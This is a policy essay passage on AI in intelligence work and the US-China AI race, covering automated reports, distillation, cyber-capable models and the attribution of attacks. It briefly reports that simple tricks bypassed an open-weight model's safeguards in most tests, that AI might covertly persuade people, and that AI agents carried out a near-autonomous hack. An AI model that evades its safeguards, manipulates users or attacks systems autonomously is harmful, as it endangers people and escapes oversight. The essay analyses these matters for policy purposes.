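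NGA has gone furthest in public. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described a standard notice that it puts on reports no person has touched. The notice reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) (Freedberg 2025). Whitworth thought it important for commanders and the president to know this. The label is a sensible form of oversight, but it differs from Vinci's. Readers learn from it that no analyst wrote the report, but they are left to check the report themselves, and a president has less time to do that than a senior analyst.

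NGA's success may not carry over to other agencies. isstracker.pl's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes AI that detects objects and flags anomalies in images but is worse than people at interpreting context. An NGA official named Markham said the agency was using AI to get information to analysts in minutes instead of hours, which still leaves analysts with plenty to do. A person can look at an image to check a claim that there are six aircraft on a runway, but not a claim about why they are there. There is still little public evidence from 2026 on how often automated reports are wrong.

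Vinci, whose company Vico sells AI for this work, told Kalb that its AI forecasts the future "better than most people" without classified information. That is a low standard for an intelligence agency, but forecasting is a good way to test whether AI can do the work. An agency could give its analysts and an AI system the same questions, score both once the outcomes are known, and then decide how much work to hand over.

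### Sharing secrets with companies

Third, Vinci recommends a whole-of-society approach, in which companies, non-profits and citizens take part in intelligence and counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies learned to share information with each other after the attacks of September 2001, and Vinci now wants them to share it with people outside government too, because companies and hospitals hold much of what foreign spies want.

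Of his examples, biological threats worry Vinci most. Watching for a genetically engineered disease would involve monitoring medical records and even people's genetic code. He doubts that the government could do all of this monitoring, or that Americans would want it to, so private companies and non-profits would have to do some of it. They would need warnings from the intelligence agencies, which know more about who might be building a weapon.

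Every recipient is another possible source of leaks. Vinci admits that many companies employ foreign nationals, some of whom may be under an adversary's control, and calls this "probably the hardest nut to crack". He suggests a spectrum of access that extends to individuals, but has not said how it would work. Cardillo thinks even the existing system of security clearances is broken. Someone visits him every five or six years to ask whether he has done anything wrong, whereas his bank notices an odd payment at once. He would accept more risk in granting access, then monitor people continuously, as banks do.

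Weiner thought the bigger problem was that agencies listen too little. Companies already send her department threat information every day, and some now run their own human sources, which used to be mostly the CIA's job. This fits Cardillo's idea of relying on American industry, but it also means a company and a police force could run sources in the same group without knowing it.

### Teaching citizens to think like intelligence officers

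Vinci also wants ordinary people to learn how foreign agencies collect data and try to influence them. He takes cybersecurity as his model, and told From the Crows' Nest that in 1993 hardly anyone outside the Pentagon and a few companies worried about hackers, but people now know to change their passwords and look out for phishing emails. Companies paid for much of the training that taught people this because they had computers to protect. Companies have less reason to protect their employees' minds, so Vinci looks to schools and non-profits, and would start with young children. The main skill is triangulation, or checking a claim against several independent sources.

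Vinci would rather not have federal agencies police what people read. Vinci supported closing the federal office that tracked foreign influence operations, because Americans don't want an intelligence agency monitoring their political reading. Agencies should still shut down a company that Russian intelligence hires to target Americans. But if an American citizen spreads the same material, even as a known foreign agent, Vinci says the First Amendment protects that speech. Private groups should then tell the public where the material came from. Vinci likes the community notes on X, where users add corrections to posts, but would rather no company controlled them.

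This position is principled, but in practice volunteers who can show that a story is false will often struggle to prove that a foreign intelligence service planted it. The agencies may have that proof in their intercepts, so Vinci's plan for citizens depends on the sharing of secrets that he finds hard to arrange.

Gerstell quotes the book as saying that "we must all become spies". He doesn't object to people being more careful about privacy and surveillance, but doubts that putting more of the burden of national security on them is "desirable, realistic, or likely to be effective". Richard Dearlove, the former head of MI6, was more hopeful on One Decision. He thought public education was feasible if a government took the lead, though he expected a good deal of social resistance.

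Trials offer some support to both sides. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), Guess, Lerner, Lyons and colleagues showed people Facebook's tips for spotting false news and asked them to rate headlines. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5%, and some of the gain was still measurable weeks later. The tips also made people trust mainstream headlines less, though trust in false ones fell more. They had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

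That side effect gives some support to Keen, who calls Vinci's argument "paranoia layered upon paranoia". Keen is too dismissive of the threat from China, since the hacking campaigns are real, but his objection is stronger when applied to Vinci's remedy. People who learn to suspect foreign spies everywhere may also stop believing accurate reports, and may start suspecting their neighbours, as American officials did with Chinese scientists.

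Training also works best against influence people can see, and Vinci expects influence to become harder to see. Vinci told One Decision that AI will start "hacking minds" through conversation, learning what motivates a person and gradually persuading them, as a case officer does with a source. On the Audible podcast, Vinci cites Rutgers University research which found that people who had used TikTok for longer viewed China's human rights record more favorably. This correlation can't show that the app changed anyone's mind. Vinci says the effect is so subtle that only large statistical studies can detect it, in which case schoolchildren who have learned to triangulate won't notice it.

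The same limit applies to data. A careful person can refuse to install an app, but can't stop hackers from copying records held by a phone company or an insurer. A member of the CFR audience asked how to control the data brokers who sell personal information and how to educate the public. Vinci answered only the second question, calling training "the only way to defend against it". Weiner pointed out that Americans had already sold their secrets to private companies, which the Constitution does not restrain as it does the government. A law against reselling those secrets would protect people who never took the training.

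## Vinci's argument in the debate over an AI race with China

American politicians often describe their country as being in an AI race with China. Foreign Affairs' *Spy vs. AI* applies the phrase to intelligence work: since a race is under way, the United States must be "first to benefit from AI" and first to protect itself from enemies who use it. But the phrase covers three different contests:

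- building the strongest models
- putting AI to use across a country's economy and public services
- using AI to spy

A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Vinci's argument is about spying, which depends partly on model-building, because a weak model can't break into a well-defended network or make sense of a stolen archive. Spying also depends on deployment, because an agency gains nothing from a model its officers don't use. But a spy service only needs a model good enough for the job, which may be some way short of the best.

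### The gap between American and Chinese models

American companies build the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models took seven months on average to reach about the same scores, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

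Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Both kinds of figure can be right, since models released months apart may score nearly the same on a test. Neither covers models that companies or governments keep private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good private models.

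For espionage, hacking ability matters more than the overall score. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, put the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had previously been six to ten months. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has since released a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry likens it to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

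The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on China, wrote in November that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Its main evidence was that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (programs that break in through a software flaw) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model announced five months earlier. The committee and Barry therefore differ by only a month or two on the size of the lead.

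The bigger change is in what a model five months behind can do. According to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for hacking.

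So the American lead protects a network only if its owner uses the extra time to patch it. A hospital that hasn't installed the patches is just as exposed to attacks using GLM-5.3 whether the best American model is one month ahead or ten.

### Distillation and the value of Chinese data

Distillation, or training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters reported this example in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), based on its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs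 to build competing models.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies sent millions of requests to American models, often through resellers that hid where the requests came from. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

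Chinese officials had already responded to the complaint at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

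The advisory documents extensive copying but gives weaker evidence of how much the copying contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs. Copying may also have limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. But the agencies say Z.ai also distilled American models, and its GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, so distillation alone can't explain either result.

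One recommendation in the advisory resembles Vinci's 2020 example of one AI system feeding false data to another. The agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to "subtly alter" their models' answers to make the copied data less useful. They also say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. This is more commercial copying than spying, but each side would be using software to deceive or test the other's software.

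This weakens the popular claim that China's mass of data gives it an edge in building models. If records of Chinese citizens were what a leading model needed, Chinese companies would have less reason to put so much effort into extracting answers from Claude and GPT. Vinci's own claim is about reading the data China has collected. Distillation somewhat strengthens that claim, because a Chinese agency can read its large store of stolen records with a model that learned some of its skills from American ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers have also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

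### The view from Beijing

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), described the threat in terms close to Vinci's. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He predicted a phase of "AI versus AI" and put political security first among six risks. He also warned that hostile forces could use AI to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk. Vinci gives a similar warning about information operations against Americans.

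Chen did not say that anyone had used either model against China, and he left out China's own hacking. As a security minister, he also has an interest in describing a large threat. Still, his fear is easy to understand, because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic's programme for defenders may look protective from Washington, but to Chinese officials it means that American companies learned of more than 10,000 flaws before anyone in China did. Those officials can't be sure that American spies won't use some of them.

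Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One side's preparations for defence look to the other like preparations for attack, so both can build up even if neither wants to. If the MSS automates its hacking because of Mythos, American agencies will detect more automated hacking and ask for more automation themselves. Chen can then cite the American programmes in the next article.

The dilemma explains only part of Chinese hacking, though. According to Lee's *Dark models* (2026), a contractor group whose clients included the MSS and the Chinese army was operating by May 2018. American restraint over Mythos would not have prevented that, but it might affect how quickly such groups automate their work with AI.

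### AI laboratories as targets

American AI companies are also targets. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Google separately reported that a China-linked group targeted proprietary AI research in North America. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations (Morris, *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*).

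David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the committee that the country needed a new map for counterintelligence. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he argues that Cold War secrets were mostly in government laboratories and military sites, whereas private companies now hold much of the technology China wants. He lists three threats to AI laboratories: hackers, insiders and distillation. His example of an insider is Leon Ding, a Google engineer with a secret business in China, who stole over 2,000 pages of the company's confidential AI material. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

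Feith asked for five things:

1. a formal effort to identify which companies foreign spies are likely to target
2. a security agreement between the government and the leading AI laboratories
3. better protection for military bases, data centres and the power grid
4. protection of the American lead in computing power
5. rebuilding important industries at home

Like Vinci, Feith wants agencies to share secret warnings with companies, but he is more specific about which companies should get them. A start-up would qualify for help when its technology became strategically important, and would take on stricter duties if it later received classified information. This partly solves a problem Vinci leaves open, which is how to widen access without causing more leaks. But an agency can't tell which start-ups Beijing wants without knowing what Chinese industry lacks, and the economic intelligence Vinci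 advocates would help it find out. Feith's priorities don't include automated analysis or training for the general public.

Vinci and Feith seem to disagree about chips. Vinci warns that an export ban may push China to develop its own faster. Feith says export controls protect perhaps America's most important technological advantage. He says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as China's, and cites estimates that Huawei may produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. Those figures suggest that Chinese chipmakers have not caught up yet, which supports Feith's view.

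But chip controls also make stealing AI more attractive. The security company CrowdStrike says Chinese hackers are stealing AI capabilities that China "cannot build fast enough", according to The Washington Times (2026). The controls also limit espionage less than they limit the training of new models. Google found hackers installing open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into, which let them use their victims' chips.

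### Deployment and trade

Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that in most sectors, deploying AI widely matters more than having the best model. Their essay is part of a series Mathew Burrows leads at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They think China may be years ahead on deployment. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

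This criticism applies to the race to build models, and Vinci could agree with most of it, since his advice to have AI do most intelligence work is also about deployment. Port robots are weak evidence of whether MSS analysts use AI well. Wide deployment also gives foreign hackers more to attack. In a country with 45 automated terminals, an intruder could watch or stop the cargo at any of them.

The point about trust is harder for Vinci to answer. Klaassen and McDonald say that democracies can't copy China's methods and will have to earn public acceptance through independent testing, openness and protection for workers. Vinci wants companies and citizens to help with intelligence, and they may be less willing if agencies rush to adopt systems whose errors outsiders can't examine.

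Gerstell faults the book for calling China an "existential threat" and neglecting trade, and adds that America must also cooperate with China. He writes that American companies operating in China give intelligence agencies opportunities to collect, but also make operations against China more complicated than operations against North Korea. That seems right, and AI now provides an example. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models.

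Some American firms therefore depend on Chinese models that learned partly from American ones. Calling China an existential threat doesn't help an official decide which of those ties to cut. Vinci is more careful in interviews and points out that economic weapons also hurt the country using them. Gerstell's criticism applies better to the book's language than to everything Vinci has said.

### Attacks that are hard to trace

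Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, worries about who can see an attacker. Lee describes a July 2026 operation against Taiwan that the Israeli security firm Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not identify which model the attackers had used.

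When hackers use Claude, Anthropic can notice, close their accounts and tell the victims. No AI company is watching when a group runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of their products. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

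AI can also help hackers replace the malware that investigators use to identify them. Lawfare describes a group called SilkParasite that used AI to develop new malware faster, so exposing one version would set it back less than before. Investigators still have other evidence, such as the choice of victims and the operators' mistakes, but they may take longer to become confident about who is responsible.

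That delay could be dangerous in a crisis. If agents enter a nuclear safety agency's network, its staff may not know whether the intruder wants to copy files or prepare sabotage. The agents' operator might not know how far they have gone either. A government that has to respond before it knows who attacked, or why, could retaliate against the wrong country or treat ordinary spying as the start of a war. In high-speed trading, which Vinci uses as a comparison, an exchange can suspend trading when programs misbehave, but no one has that power over two rival spy services.

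### Whether a rival's automation leaves a choice

Vinci argues that an intelligence agency has to automate when a rival does, just as hedge funds had to once their competitors did. The argument is strongest for defence. If software can find and exploit a flaw within hours, a security team that reviews every alert by hand will often be too late, whatever its government thinks about an AI race.

The argument is weaker for analysis, because a report on Chinese plans for Taiwan can usually wait an hour for someone to check it. China's use of AI to read files faster doesn't require the United States to stop checking its own conclusions.

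Even in hacking, the evidence suggests that people can keep a role. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, human operators decided whether to move from reconnaissance to attack. The United States could require the same of its own hackers without an agreement, and that evidence suggests it would not fall behind the Chinese group by doing so. Such a rule would be harder to defend if fully automated attacks began to succeed against well-chosen intelligence targets.

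According to Lee's essay, industry leaders spoke in September 2026 of a need to slow AI development, while opponents feared that a voluntary slowdown would help China. Vinci's argument about spying is not by itself an argument against a slowdown, which would limit work on stronger models but let agencies keep automating with the ones they had. If only American companies slowed down, however, defenders would lose some of the head start that let them repair flaws before models like GLM-5.3 arrived.

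The two governments could also agree to limit spying itself, perhaps by putting nuclear safety agencies and hospitals off limits or by requiring a person to approve each attack. China's failure to keep to its 2015 understanding with Obama on commercial cyberespionage is a discouraging precedent. A rule about methods would be especially hard to check. CNAS (2026) says the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack used new AI capabilities or conventional techniques, let alone whether a person approved it. A rule about targets looks more practical, since a hospital that finds an intruder at least knows that someone has broken the rule, though investigators would still have to establish who did it.

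The US and China have some common ground to build on. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is non-binding guidance, but if the Chinese government worries about losing control of AI agents, it has its own reason to keep people in charge of them.

The best reply on Vinci's side is that restraint would also require good intelligence. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would want to know whether the other had a hidden data centre, because neither could rely on the other's word. American agencies would need people who understood chips and power supplies, and software that could search satellite images and purchase records. Vinci already calls for much of this. But the agencies would also need to check their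 findings carefully, because a false report of Chinese cheating could end the agreement.
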